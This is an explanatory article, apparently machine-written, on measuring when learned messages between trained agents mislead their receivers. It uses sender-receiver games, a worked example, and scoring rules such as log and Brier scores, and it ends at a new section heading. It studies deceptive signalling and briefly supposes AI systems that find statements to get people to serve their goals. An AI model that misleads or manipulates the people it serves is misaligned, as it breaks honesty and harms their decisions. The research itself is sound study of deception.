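# Measuring whether learned signals between AI agents mislead their receivers

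## How a learned message can mislead: the setting and a worked example

Emergent communication is the branch of machine learning that studies how artificial agents learn to signal to each other without being given a language. Researchers connect two or more neural networks by a channel and reward them for their results at some task. The networks learn how to use the symbols on the channel during training, and a message whose use is learned this way is called a learned signal. Much of the early work rewarded the agents jointly, so an informative message helped both. When the agents' rewards differ, training can also produce messages that leave the receiver with less accurate beliefs than it had before.

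Showing that one agent has misled another takes care, because their learned signals have no predefined meanings. An observer who translates the signals into English will soon see lies in them, whether or not the sender is misleading the receiver. A small model from game theory helps by making the relevant quantities explicit.

### The sender-receiver game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in 1969, and Skyrms (2008) built a general theory of signalling on it in *Signals*. Nature picks a state at random. One agent, the sender, observes the state and sends a message. The other agent, the receiver, sees only the message and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine each agent's payoff. In Lewis's version, the two agents always get the same payoff, and each state has exactly one right action.

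An agent's policy gives the probability of each message or action, given what the agent observes. The sender's policy is a table of message probabilities with one row per state, and the receiver's is a table of action probabilities with one row per message. Martínez sets out the game this way in *Deception as Cooperation* and points out that the two tables, together with the probabilities of the states, determine the probability of every combination of state, message and action. In a trained system, a neural network replaces each table, but if there are few states and messages, an experimenter can recover the table by running the network on every possible input.

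Messages in this game affect the payoffs only through what the receiver does. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, apply the idea to learning agents by separating communication actions from environment actions and attaching no penalty to communication. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that such messages also do not bind the sender to anything and have no intrinsic link to the facts, which leaves room for deceit.

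### How training produces a code

Skyrms describes a very simple kind of learner. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls of a different colour for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, holding balls of a different colour for each act. In every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the state it observes and sends the matching signal. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the matching act. If the act is rewarded, each agent adds another ball of the colour it drew to the same urn. Neither agent has a strategy or a model of the other. Yet with two equally likely states, two signals, two acts and a shared reward, Skyrms reports a proof that the process converges, with probability one, to a code in which the act always fits the state. Which signal ends up with which state is a matter of chance, since both arrangements earn the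 same reward.

Deep networks do something similar on a larger scale. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes the usual game. The sender observes an object and emits a string of symbols, the receiver picks an object from a set of candidates, and a reward for a correct pick drives the updates to both networks. A common update rule is REINFORCE. Intuitively, it increases the weight of actions that led to positive reward and decreases the weight of the others, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. At the start, the symbols have no meaning and no rules of use. When the symbols are discrete and the agents learn from reward alone, each network is part of the other's environment, and neither has access to the other's internal states.

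Reward determines what a code has to achieve but almost nothing else about it. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which agents learned to pick out a target from two photographs of everyday objects, drawn from about 500 categories. When other researchers later showed trained agents blobs of random noise instead of photographs, the agents communicated nearly as well. The symbols probably conveyed some comparison of surface properties between the two images, and evidently did not name objects such as dogs and cars.

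When the sender and receiver share payoffs, training does not favor misleading messages, because a message that leads to the wrong action lowers the sender's payoff as much as the receiver's. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, note that Skyrms extended David Lewis's games to agents with conflicting interests, and that the sender may then have a motive to deceive. But the conflict has to be partial. If the payoffs were opposed in every state, a receiver would gain nothing by attending to free messages from a sender that had adapted to it, and a message that the receiver ignores cannot mislead it. Lin and colleagues likewise note that a sender's message has to benefit the receiver too, or the receiver will not act on it.

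### The running example

Before any message arrives, the state is Good with probability 1/3 and Bad with probability 2/3 (the prior probabilities). In Good, the sender always sends message m1. In Bad, it sends m1 a quarter of the time and m2 otherwise. The receiver either accepts or rejects. It earns 1 for accepting in Good or rejecting in Bad and 0 otherwise, so it accepts if Good is more likely than Bad and otherwise rejects. The sender earns 1 whenever the receiver accepts, regardless of the state, so their interests conflict only in Bad.

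Without a message the receiver would reject every time and be right in two rounds out of three. With one, it can replace the prior by a posterior, the probability of each state given the message, which Bayes' rule supplies:

P(m1) = (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

P(Good | m1) = (1/3 × 1) ÷ 1/2 = 2/3

The sender therefore sends m1 in half of all rounds, and m1 raises the probability of Good from 1/3 to 2/3, which is enough for the receiver to accept. The sender sends m2 only in Bad, so m2 lowers the probability of Good to zero and the receiver rejects.

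| State | Message | Share of all rounds | Posterior of the true state | Action | Sender earns | Receiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | m1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | accept | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | m1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | accept | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | m2 | 1/2 | 1 | reject | 0 | 1 |

In the row for m1 in Bad, the probability of the true state falls from 2/3 under the prior to 1/3 after the message. A message is misleading if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate, by a stated measure and against a stated baseline. Here the measure is the probability the receiver gives the true state, and the baseline is the prior. The next section introduces finer scores. By this definition, m1 misleads when the sender sends it in Bad but not in Good, where it raises the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/3.

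The receiver makes no mistake in this example. It is calibrated, meaning that its posterior matches the true frequency of states given the message under the sender's current policy. Exactly two-thirds of the rounds in which m1 arrives are Good. The receiver also benefits from the messages, with an average payoff of 5/6 per round, compared with 2/3 without them. Still, in one round out of six, the message moves it further from the truth. The sender averages 1/2 per round, compared with 1/3 if it sent m1 only when the state was Good.

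This example closely resembles what economists call the recommendation letter problem. A student is strong with probability 1/3. The professor knows whether the student is strong, but the recruiter sees only the professor's letter. The professor earns 1 for every hire, while the recruiter earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one and gets nothing for not hiring. Lin and colleagues analyse a professor who recommends every strong student and recommends weak ones with probability 1/2 − ε. Setting ε to 1/4 gives the running example, with the same posterior of 2/3 and the same expected payoff of 1/2 for the sender. The recruiter's payoffs are on a different scale but lead to the same choices.

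The running example is a snapshot from the middle of training, not an equilibrium, which is a pair of policies where neither agent could gain by changing only its own. While the receiver accepts after m1, the sender in Bad earns 1 by sending m1 and 0 by sending m2. Training therefore raises q, the share of the time the sender sends m1 in Bad, from its current value of 1/4. The posterior probability of Good after m1 is 1/(1 + 2q), which falls as q grows and equals 1/2 when q = 1/2. If q rises further, the receiver does better to reject after m1 as well as after m2, and the messages no longer affect its choice.

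This game has no equilibrium in which the receiver ever accepts. In equilibrium the sender uses only the messages that bring acceptance most often, so every message in use must bring it equally often. But the probability of Good starts at 1/3, and at least one message in use must leave it at or below that, so the receiver rejects after that message and therefore after all of them. Lin and colleagues observed this collapse in their experiments. Plain policy-gradient training (the family that includes REINFORCE) ended in the worst outcome for both agents. The sender reached its best outcome when training also constrained it to keep its messages worth following.

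Commitment can also stop the slide. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a version in which the sender fixes its policy at the start of each run of 50 interactions, and the receiver sees that policy along with the message. The sender then does best by recommending weak students half the time. The paper's simple trial-and-error learners settled near this optimum, recommending every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. The receiver in the running example can't see the sender's policy, so it has only the message and what it has learned from past rounds.

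### What "belief" means for a network

The posterior of 2/3 was calculated from the prior and the sender's policy, without using the receiver's network, so one can question in what sense it is a belief. Fallis and Lewis, following Skyrms, do not require the receiver to have a mental life. They speak of the probabilities of the states "from the standpoint of the receiver". From the sender's standpoint, each probability is zero or one because the sender has seen the state. On this usage, a message can mislead without producing a definite false belief. For example, a big bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor holds a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make the opponent fold.

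Fallis and Lewis also assume that the receiver responds optimally to the sender's policy, and they allow that evolution or learning might have produced this response without any reasoning. The assumption may be false for a network still in training. If the sender sent m1 only in Good until recently, the receiver may still act as though m1 guaranteed Good. Its behaviour alone would not reveal this, because accepting after m1 is compatible with any probability of Good above one half. A claim that a message misled a trained receiver therefore has to specify whether it concerns the posterior of an ideal, calibrated receiver or an estimate of what this particular network has learned.

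### Lying and misleading

Lying is saying something false under a convention, while misleading is moving a belief away from the truth. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) formally distinguishes the two. A message may have an accepted meaning, which is the set of states that both parties understand it to stand for. The message is a lie if the actual state is outside that set, whatever the receiver concludes from it. Deception, for Sobel, depends on beliefs and doesn't require accepted meanings. If every letter of recommendation exaggerates and every recruiter discounts the exaggeration correctly, the letters contain lies but deceive nobody. Conversely, an honest statement can lead its audience to a wrong conclusion.

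On Sobel's definition, a message with no accepted meaning is neither a lie nor true, and learned signals start out with no accepted meaning. An experimenter who prints "Good" beside m1 in a log has added a label that the agents never agreed to. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, some training runs ended with the symbol 1 for strong students and others with 0, and the receiver followed the code in either case. In Sreenivas and Larson's experiments, the sender sometimes settled on the policy already described and sometimes on one that recommended no strong students and 55% of the weak ones. The second policy is the first with the symbols swapped, since every strong student and 45% of the weak ones now get no recommendation. It looks perverse only if "recommend" is given its English meaning.

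The way agents use a learned code doesn't settle whether a sender is lying, because the same use fits more than one convention. Skyrms holds that learning creates conventions, so a settled code could perhaps acquire meanings against which a sender can lie, but someone would have to infer those meanings from the use of the symbols. In the running example, the sender lies whenever it sends m1 in Bad if m1 means "Good", but tells the truth every time if m1 means "Good with probability two-thirds". Sobel shows that a language with words for every probability distribution over states allows an honest reading of any equilibrium in a cheap-talk game, and the same relabelling works on a snapshot. The receiver's posterior moves by the same amount on either reading of m1, which is a good reason to start with the receiver's beliefs rather than with whether the sender lies.

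### Four separate questions

Suppose that m1 arrives and the state is Bad. We can ask four questions about the message: whether it moved the receiver's belief away from the truth, whether it changed the receiver's action, whether the sender gained, and whether the sender sent it because it misleads. In the running example, the first three answers are yes, because the receiver's probability of Bad drops from 2/3 to 1/3, the receiver accepts instead of rejecting, and the sender earns 1 instead of 0. Modest changes to the example make some of these answers yes and others no.

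If the sender uses m1 in three-quarters of Bad rounds instead of one quarter, the posterior of Good after m1 is 0.4. In Bad rounds, m1 still moves the receiver's belief in the wrong direction, but the receiver rejects, as it would have without the message, and the sender gains nothing. If the sender instead keeps to the original quarter but has the same payoffs as the receiver, sending m1 in Bad rounds shifts the receiver's belief and changes its action, and both agents lose. A message can also carry information but have no effect. Lowe and colleagues call it positive signalling when messages depend statistically on the sender's observations or actions, and positive listening when messages influence the receiver's behaviour. They trained agents that showed positive signalling without positive listening.

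Several biologists and philosophers call a misleading message "functional deception" if it benefits its sender, even if the sender has no intent. Researchers disagree about whether benefit is enough to justify the word "deception", and a later section covers the rival definitions. For intentional deception, the sender must also mislead the receiver because of the effect that the false belief will have.

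A table of frequencies cannot establish that. Two senders could both send m1 in a quarter of Bad rounds for different reasons. One does so because it was rewarded when the receiver accepted. The other has a blurred view of the state and mistakes Bad for Good one time in four. The posteriors, actions and payoffs are identical in both cases. A clear view of the state would stop the second sender from sending m1 in Bad rounds, but not the first. Even this difference would show only that the first sender's policy does not rest on a perceptual error. Reward for acceptances could have produced the same policy in a learner made of urns of coloured balls, which contain no representation of what the receiver believes.

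## Scoring how far a message moves beliefs from the truth

When the sender in the running example sends m1 in Bad, the probability of the true state drops from 2/3 to 1/3. With only two states, any probability one state loses goes to the other, so any sensible measure scores this as a move away from the truth. With three or more states, a message can raise the probability of both the true state and a false one, and whether it misleads then depends on the measure.

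### Skyrms's vector and his test for misinformation

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it moves the probabilities of the states. For each state, he takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between its probability given the signal and its prior probability:

log2 [P(state | message) ÷ P(state)]

An entry of +1 means that the signal doubles the state's probability, −1 that it halves it, and 0 that it leaves it unchanged. Skyrms calls the list of entries, one per state, the informational content of the signal. With Good listed first, the vector for m1 is ⟨+1, −1⟩ and the vector for m2 is ⟨−∞, +0.585⟩. The −∞ means that m2 reduces the probability of Good to zero. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, explains that Skyrms treats ordinary propositional content, the kind expressed in a "that" clause, as a special case that arises when a signal rules some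 states out. Since m2 rules out Good, it has the content that the state is Bad, while m1 rules out neither state and has only its vector.

To get a single quantity, Skyrms averages the entries, weighting each by the posterior probability of its state. The result is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions a and b:

D(a ‖ b) = sum over states of a(state) × log2 [a(state) ÷ b(state)]

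The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here a is the posterior and b is the prior, which gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 bit for m1 and 0.585 bit for m2. The amount for m1 is the same whether the true state is Good or Bad, so it can't show whether the receiver has moved towards the truth or away from it.

Skyrms therefore adds a test: a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any other state. By this test, m1 carries misinformation in Bad but not in Good. Godfrey-Smith points out that many signals in larger games will carry both accurate information and misinformation, since they can raise the probability of a false state as well as the true one.

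### The shell game

Fallis and Lewis argue that the second half of the test is wrong. In their example, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you lift the third cup and find nothing. Your probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the second cup, the probability you give the empty first cup has risen, so Skyrms's test counts what you saw as misinformation. But you have only eliminated a false possibility, and the odds between the two remaining cups haven't changed.

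Skyrms's leading example contains this shift. The game has three equally likely states, and the sender uses one message for the first two and another for the third. Skyrms calls the shared message a half-truth because in each of the first two states it raises the probability of the other. Godfrey-Smith replies that the message is true, since it means "state 1 or state 2", and that a sender does not deceive merely by saying less than it knows.

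The test also gives odd results when one piece of evidence follows another. Suppose the first state is true and some evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This counts as misinformation because the false second state has become more probable. Evidence that then moves the probabilities straight back also counts, because the false third state becomes more probable. So does evidence that instead moves them on to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), for the same reason. But the two steps together, from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), don't count as misinformation, because the true state has become more probable and both false states less probable.

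Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's idea that a misleading signal moves the probabilities further from the truth, but they replace his test with one that counts a signal as misleading if and only if it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. Their test requires a measure of inaccuracy, which statisticians call a scoring rule.

### Two scoring rules and where they conflict

A scoring rule takes a set of probabilities and the true state and returns a number. The logarithmic rule looks only at the probability of the true state:

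log score = −log2 P(true state)

The log rule scores a receiver's beliefs as −log2 of the probability they give the actual state, so certainty in the truth gets the best score, 0, and there is no worst score. Godfrey-Smith derives this rule from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth, written as probability 1 on the actual state, and the posterior. If the posterior is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the second state is actual, the receiver is one bit from the truth. Subtracting the score after a message from the score before it gives the log-score change, which is log2 of the actual state's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. This is also the entry for the actual state in Skyrms's vector. Under the log rule, a message misleads exactly when it lowers the probability of the actual state, which keeps the first half of Skyrms's test and drops the second.

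The Brier rule takes every state into account. Give the true state the value 1 and each false state the value 0, then add up the squared gaps between these values and the probabilities:

Brier score = sum over states of (P(state) − value of state)²

Scores run from 0 for certainty in the truth to 2 for certainty in a falsehood. With three equally probable states, the score is (1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67. Both rules are proper, meaning that an agent expects its best score when it reports the probabilities it holds.

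In the shell game, beliefs improve under both rules. The log score improves by 0.585 bit, and the Brier score falls from 0.67 to 0.50. But the rules give conflicting results for other shifts. In every row below, the second state is the true one.

| Before the message | After the message | Log-score change (positive is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | +0.585 bit | 0.67 to 0.50 |
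| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.64, 0.36, 0) | +0.11 bit | 0.67 to 0.82 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (7/9, 2/9, 0) | −0.585 bit | 0.67 to 1.21 |
| (4/9, 1/9, 4/9) | (4/5, 1/5, 0) | +0.85 bit | 1.19 to 1.28 |
| (0.68, 0.30, 0.02) | (0.36, 0.28, 0.36) | −0.10 bit | 0.95 to 0.78 |

The shift to (0.64, 0.36, 0) could come from a sender that uses one message in 64% of rounds in the first state, in 36% of rounds in the second, and never in the third. The message makes the true state slightly more probable, so the log score improves. But it puts all the remaining probability on a single false state, so the Brier score gets worse, because squaring penalizes one large error more than two small ones. The last row shows the reverse conflict. The probability of the true state falls slightly, which worsens the log score, but the rest is spread evenly over the false states, which improves the Brier score.

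Formal epistemologists have not settled which rule is right. Fallis and Lewis stay neutral, but they show that some cases need no choice between rules. For the shift from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0), they compare the start and end points with a third set of probabilities, (2/3, 1/3, 0). The end point is clearly worse than this third set because it gives the truth less probability and the false first state more. The starting point is at least as good as the third set because it gives the truth the same probability and splits the rest between two false states instead of putting it all on one. The shift therefore reduces accuracy under every measure epistemologists have proposed.

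If one rule must be chosen, there is a reasonable case for the log rule. Fallis and Lewis hold that eliminating a false possibility is always progress, and the fourth row shows that the Brier rule can violate this principle. The message there only rules out the third state, leaving the odds between the other two at four to one, yet the Brier score gets worse. Under the log rule, ruling out a false state never worsens the score. Log-score changes also add up over successive messages. In the sequence that caused problems for Skyrms's test, the first step gains 0.263 bit. Undoing that step loses 0.263 bit, while going on to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) instead gains another 0.322 bit, for a total of 0.585.

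The argument against the log score is that a receiver's choices also depend on the probabilities it gives to the false states. Suppose a receiver has to pick the right act for each of three states. At (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) it can only guess, and it will be right a third of the time. If the second state is true, a message that moves the receiver to (0.64, 0.36, 0) improves its log score but leads it to pick the act for the first state, which is certain to be wrong. An experimenter with three or more states should therefore compute both scores and report any message on which they differ. With two states, as in the running example, the scores always agree on whether a message brought the receiver closer to the truth.

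### Why a calibrated receiver gains on average

The log-score changes in the running example are simple to compute. In Good, m1 doubles the probability of the true state, a gain of 1 bit, and in Bad it halves it, a loss of 1 bit. When m2 arrives, the probability of Bad rises from 2/3 to 1, a gain of log2(3/2), or 0.585 bit. These three cases make up a third, a sixth and a half of all rounds, so the average is

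1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × (−1) + 1/2 × 0.585 = 0.459 bit

The mutual information between state and message gives the same number without measuring accuracy. It is the average amount by which the messages reduce the receiver's uncertainty about the state, measured by Shannon entropy. Before any message, that uncertainty is 0.918 bit. After m1 it is still 0.918 bit, because the odds are now two to one the other way, and after m2 it is zero. Each message arrives in half the rounds, so the average uncertainty after a message is 0.459 bit, a reduction of 0.459 bit.

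The two figures agree because the receiver is calibrated. To see what happens in general, write p(s) for the prior probability of state s, p(s | m) for the calibrated posterior after message m, and r(s | m) for the posterior that the receiver actually has. For any state and message, the log-score change splits into two parts:

log2 [r(s | m) ÷ p(s)] = log2 [p(s | m) ÷ p(s)] − log2 [p(s | m) ÷ r(s | m)]

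Now average both sides over all rounds, giving each pair of state and message its actual frequency. The average of the first part on the right is the definition of mutual information. For the second part, fix a message and average over the states that accompany it. This gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the calibrated posterior and the receiver's posterior after that message, so

average log-score change = mutual information − average over messages of D(calibrated posterior ‖ receiver's posterior)

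The divergence is never negative, so a receiver with the correct prior can gain at most the mutual information on average. A calibrated receiver gains exactly that amount, and because mutual information is also never negative, messages never mislead a calibrated receiver on average. If the receiver's prior is wrong, the right side of the formula needs an extra term, D(true prior ‖ receiver's prior). Without it, an experimenter would credit the sender with information when the receiver had only dropped a bad prior.

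For a calibrated receiver, there is a shortcut that needs no posteriors. Bayes' rule implies that

p(s | m) ÷ p(s) = p(m | s) ÷ p(m)

A message lowers the probability of the true state exactly when the sender uses it less often in that state than overall. The sender uses m1 in a quarter of Bad rounds and in half of all rounds. The ratio is 1/2, and its base-2 logarithm is -1, a loss of 1 bit. If the receiver is calibrated, an experimenter can find every misleading pair of state and message by counting how often the sender uses each message in each state.

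This symmetry also shows that averages can hide misleading messages. The average change over all rounds in which a given message arrives is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, as is the average over all rounds in which a given state occurs, so neither can be negative. Over all uses of m1, the receiver gains an average of 1/3 bit. Over all Bad rounds, it gains an average of 0.19 bit, because m2 arrives in three-quarters of them and its gains outweigh the losses from m1. The loss of 1 bit appears only when the experimenter scores m1 in Bad rounds separately. Because these averages can't be negative, no sender can mislead a calibrated receiver in every round, at least when the measure is the log score and the baseline is the prior.

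Large losses must also be rare for a calibrated receiver. The ratio of the true state's prior to its posterior averages at most 1, and a loss of k bits means a ratio of 2^k, so a loss of k bits or more can occur in at most a fraction 1/2^k of rounds. That is half of rounds for a loss of at least 1 bit, and one round in 1,024 for a loss of at least 10 bits. In the running example, a loss of 1 bit occurs in a sixth of rounds, well below the limit of half.

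The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* calls for an account of signals that systematically make receivers update in the wrong direction, rather than signals that happened to mislead once. A message can systematically mislead a calibrated receiver in the sense that it does so every time it is sent in a particular state, as m1 does in Bad. But a calibrated receiver's updates can't be in the wrong direction on average, over all rounds or even over the uses of one message.

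Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. He argues that philosophers have concentrated on the information in particular signals and lost sight of what signals are for, which is to connect states with acts. He takes the whole channel as the unit, from the states the sender observes to the acts the receiver performs, and measures its rate by the mutual information between the two. In the running example, the receiver always accepts after m1 and rejects after m2, so the rate is the same 0.459 bit. This rate measures how well the arrangement works as a whole, which a receiver would need to know when deciding whether to keep listening. But a receiver that loses a bit in one round out of six and a receiver that never loses anything can have channels with the same rate, so a study of misleading messages needs the separate scores.

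### When the sender changes and the receiver does not

Training can break calibration within a few updates. Suppose the experimenter freezes the receiver of the running example, so that it still gives Good a probability of 2/3 after m1, while the sender goes on learning and ends up sending m1 in every state. The log-score change is still +1 bit in Good and −1 bit in Bad, but m1 now arrives in all of the Bad rounds, and the average is

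1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 bit

The identity gives the same answer. A message that the sender uses in every state carries no information, so the mutual information is zero. The calibrated posterior after m1 is now the prior, (1/3, 2/3), and its divergence from the receiver's (2/3, 1/3) is 1/3 bit. The messages now mislead the receiver on average, which could not happen while it was calibrated. The receiver also earns less than it would by ignoring the channel, since it accepts every time and is right in only one round in three. Once it retrains, its posterior after m1 returns to the prior, the average change is 0, and it rejects every time. Fallis and Lewis likewise hold that a message sent in every state is uninformative rather than misleading.

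The table below gives the averages for other policies. The sender always sends m1 in Good rounds, and q is the share of Bad rounds in which it sends m1. The frozen receiver keeps the beliefs that were correct for q = 1/4.

| q | Calibrated receiver's average (mutual information) | Frozen receiver's average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.918 bit | 0.723 bit | 0.195 bit |
| 1/4 | 0.459 bit | 0.459 bit | 0 |
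| 1/2 | 0.252 bit | 0.195 bit | 0.057 bit |
| 3/4 | 0.109 bit | −0.069 bit | 0.178 bit |
| 1 | 0 | −0.333 bit | 0.333 bit |

The frozen receiver's average gain turns negative when q passes roughly 0.68. At q = 1/2 it is still better off than it would be with no messages, but it already gains less than a calibrated receiver would. A shortfall is not in itself a sign of deceit. At q = 0 the sender is perfectly informative, and the receiver still gains 0.195 bit less than a calibrated one would because it doesn't trust m1 enough. The divergence term doesn't distinguish too little trust from too much, though the difference matters.

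With two states, the scoring rules agree on whether each message moves beliefs toward the truth, but overconfidence can make the average very sensitive to the choice of rule. For example, a receiver that learned its beliefs while the sender was honest might give Good a probability of 0.999 after m1, although the sender has since moved to q = 1/4. Every time m1 arrives in Bad, the receiver's log score falls by about 9.4 bits, and its average log-score change is −0.74 bit. Yet its average Brier score improves by 0.11, because the Brier rule limits the penalty for a single error. Its actions and payoffs are the same as the calibrated receiver's. If it had given Good a probability of 1, a single m1 in Bad would have made the average log-score change minus infinity.

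All of these figures use the receiver's posterior, r(s | m). It is given in the example, but in a trained network an experimenter has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate directly affect the score.

### Misleading compared with what?

Every score so far compares the receiver's posterior with its prior, which should be its belief just before the message, after any observations of its own. This comparison assumes that the alternative to the message is no message. But a sender in a trained system often has to emit some symbol each round, so the alternative to sending m1 is sending another symbol, such as m2.

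Sobel builds this into his definition of deception, which gives the prior no special place. A message m is deceptive in state s if there is another message n, one that leaves s with some probability, such that

belief after m = w × (belief after n) + (1 − w) × ρ

Here ρ is a belief that gives the true state zero probability, and the weight w is at least 0 and less than 1. The belief after m is thus a weighted mix of the belief after n and ρ. Sobel takes the receiver's beliefs as given, so the definition applies whether or not they are calibrated.

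In Bad, the only alternative to m1 is m2, which gives the belief (0, 1), with Good listed first. The belief after m1 is (2/3, 1/3), which equals 1/3 × (0, 1) + 2/3 × (1, 0), so m1 is deceptive. In Good, m1 is not deceptive, because m2 would give the true state zero probability and so doesn't qualify as an alternative. Sending m2 in Bad is not deceptive either, because it makes the receiver certain of the truth. Sobel uses a game with the same structure to show that deception in his sense can occur in equilibrium, where the receiver makes no mistakes about the sender's strategy.

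Sobel's definition agrees with the comparison with the prior in these cases, but not in all. Suppose the sender had a third message after which the receiver gave Bad a probability of 0.8. Sending it in Bad would improve on the prior by 0.263 bit, but it would still be deceptive on Sobel's definition, because m2 would have brought the receiver closer to the truth. Conversely, take an uncalibrated receiver that gives Bad a probability of 1/3 after m1 and 1/2 after m2. In Bad, both messages leave it further from the truth than its prior of 2/3, but sending m2 is not deceptive on Sobel's definition, because m2 is the better of the two available messages. Sobel proves that when the number of messages is finite, the sender always has some strategy that doesn't deceive. There is no such guarantee with the prior as baseline, because every message may mislead a badly calibrated receiver.

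The definition needs no scoring rule, but when there are three or more states, it cannot compare many pairs of beliefs. Suppose the second state is true. The belief (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) on every proposed measure, but diluting (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) with error cannot produce it, because dilution can't remove all the probability of the third state while leaving some for the second. A message that led to (7/9, 2/9, 0) would therefore not be deceptive if the only alternative left the receiver at the prior. In the game from which Fallis and Lewis take this belief, another message leads to (2/9, 7/9, 0), and the message that leads to (7/9, 2/9, 0) is deceptive compared with that one.

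Sobel's baseline also depends on messages that the sender never uses. In Skyrms's three-state game, the message shared by the first two states is not deceptive if the only other message means the third state. Adding an unused symbol that would convince the receiver of the second state if sent makes the shared message deceptive in that state, even though play is unchanged. A trained network responds to every possible input, including inputs absent from its training. Five-symbol messages drawn from ten symbols give 100,000 possibilities, and some may by accident produce more accurate beliefs than the message the sender has learned. Experimenters who apply the definition should state whether the alternatives include every possible message or only those the sender uses.

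Sobel shows how to restore the prior as a point of comparison. If silence is one of the messages and the receiver doesn't update on it, then a message that leaves the receiver further from the truth, in his sense, than the prior is deceptive. He adds that receivers will generally learn something from silence. For example, a sender that went silent only in Bad would reveal the state.

Full information is a more demanding baseline. The shortfall from it is the log score after the message, which is 0.585 bit for m1 in Good, 1.585 bits for m1 in Bad and zero for m2. By this standard, anything short of complete disclosure counts against the sender, including m1 in Good, which doubled the probability of the truth. Some deception researchers hold that preventing someone from becoming better informed is enough for deception, but Fallis and Lewis side with the majority of philosophers, who call this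 keeping someone in the dark rather than deceiving them. The full-information score is useful for measuring how much a sender withholds, but that should have a separate name from misleading.

One could also compare the receiver's belief with what the message would mean in some reference code. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, give the example of birds that make false alarm calls to scatter a flock and take its food. If the call meant whatever accompanies it, it would mean "a predator, or a bird that wants your food", and it could never be false. They instead fix the meaning by how animals use the call in contexts where sender and receiver have the same interests. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, uses the information that the signal would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own message. The running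 example has no separate contexts of common interest, and Skyrms and Barrett accept that their proposal gives no answer in such cases. It has no separating equilibrium either, so applying Birch's idea would mean choosing a modified game, perhaps one in which the sender shares the receiver's payoffs. Reference codes are a way to decide whether a message is false, but the prior remains the simplest baseline for deciding whether it moved the receiver away from the truth. The comparison with other messages is a useful second baseline where the sender can't stay silent.

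### Deception as misinformation in expectation

*a criteron for deception*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the log score to define deception. It proposes that Alice deceives Bob with a statement if she expects it to make him more surprised to learn the truth as she understands it. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability Bob gives to the actual state, so a statement is deceptive if the expected change in Bob's log score is negative under Alice's beliefs about the world and about Bob. The essay calls this "misinformation on expectation".

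In the essay's first version, Alice deceives Bob if she expects her statement to increase the divergence between his beliefs and hers. This matches the version based on surprise if, in Alice's model, Bob's beliefs are independent of the true state, but the two versions can differ otherwise. For example, a patient who describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist expects the doctor to become confident of some diagnosis that the patient now considers unlikely. The patient therefore expects the gap between their beliefs to grow, so the first version would count an honest description as deceptive. The version based on surprise would not, because the patient doesn't expect the doctor to end up further from the truth.

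A sender can meet the criterion even with a calibrated receiver, which gains on average, because the sender observes the state before it sends its message. If it took its expectation before observing the state, it could never meet the criterion with such a receiver. When the state is Bad, a sender that knows the state and how the receiver will respond expects m1 to raise the receiver's surprise at the truth from 0.585 to 1.585 bits, which meets the criterion.

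The criterion distinguishes the two senders from the end of the previous section, even though their messages have identical frequencies. When the state looks Good to the sender with the blurred view, it is Good two times out of three, so the expected log-score change from m1 is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = +1/3 bit, and the message isn't deceptive. The other sender sees the state clearly but still sends m1 in a quarter of Bad rounds, and in those rounds the expected change is −1 bit. Basing the expectation on what the sender observes excludes honest mistakes, which a score based only on the actual state can't do.

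The difficulty is that the essay limits its criterion to systems that model the world, model how other systems model it, and use those models to choose what to show them. The essay presents the criterion as a way around the question of intent, but it also describes AI systems that might find the statements that get people to serve the systems' goals, without ever analysing whether those statements are true. Such a system may mislead people often, but if it represents neither the truth of its statements nor its audience's beliefs, it has no expectation about anyone's surprise, so the criterion doesn't strictly apply.

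An experimenter can calculate the missing expectation by working out the probability of each state given what the sender observed, then averaging the receiver's log-score changes weighted by those probabilities. This requires the sender's observations and the receiver's responses, but no access to the sender's internal representations. The result is −1 bit for the sender with a clear view and +1/3 bit for the sender with a blurred one. An agent with the sender's observations could have expected m1 to change the receiver's log score by these amounts, but the figures don't show that the trained sender expected this.

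## Estimating what a trained receiver believes

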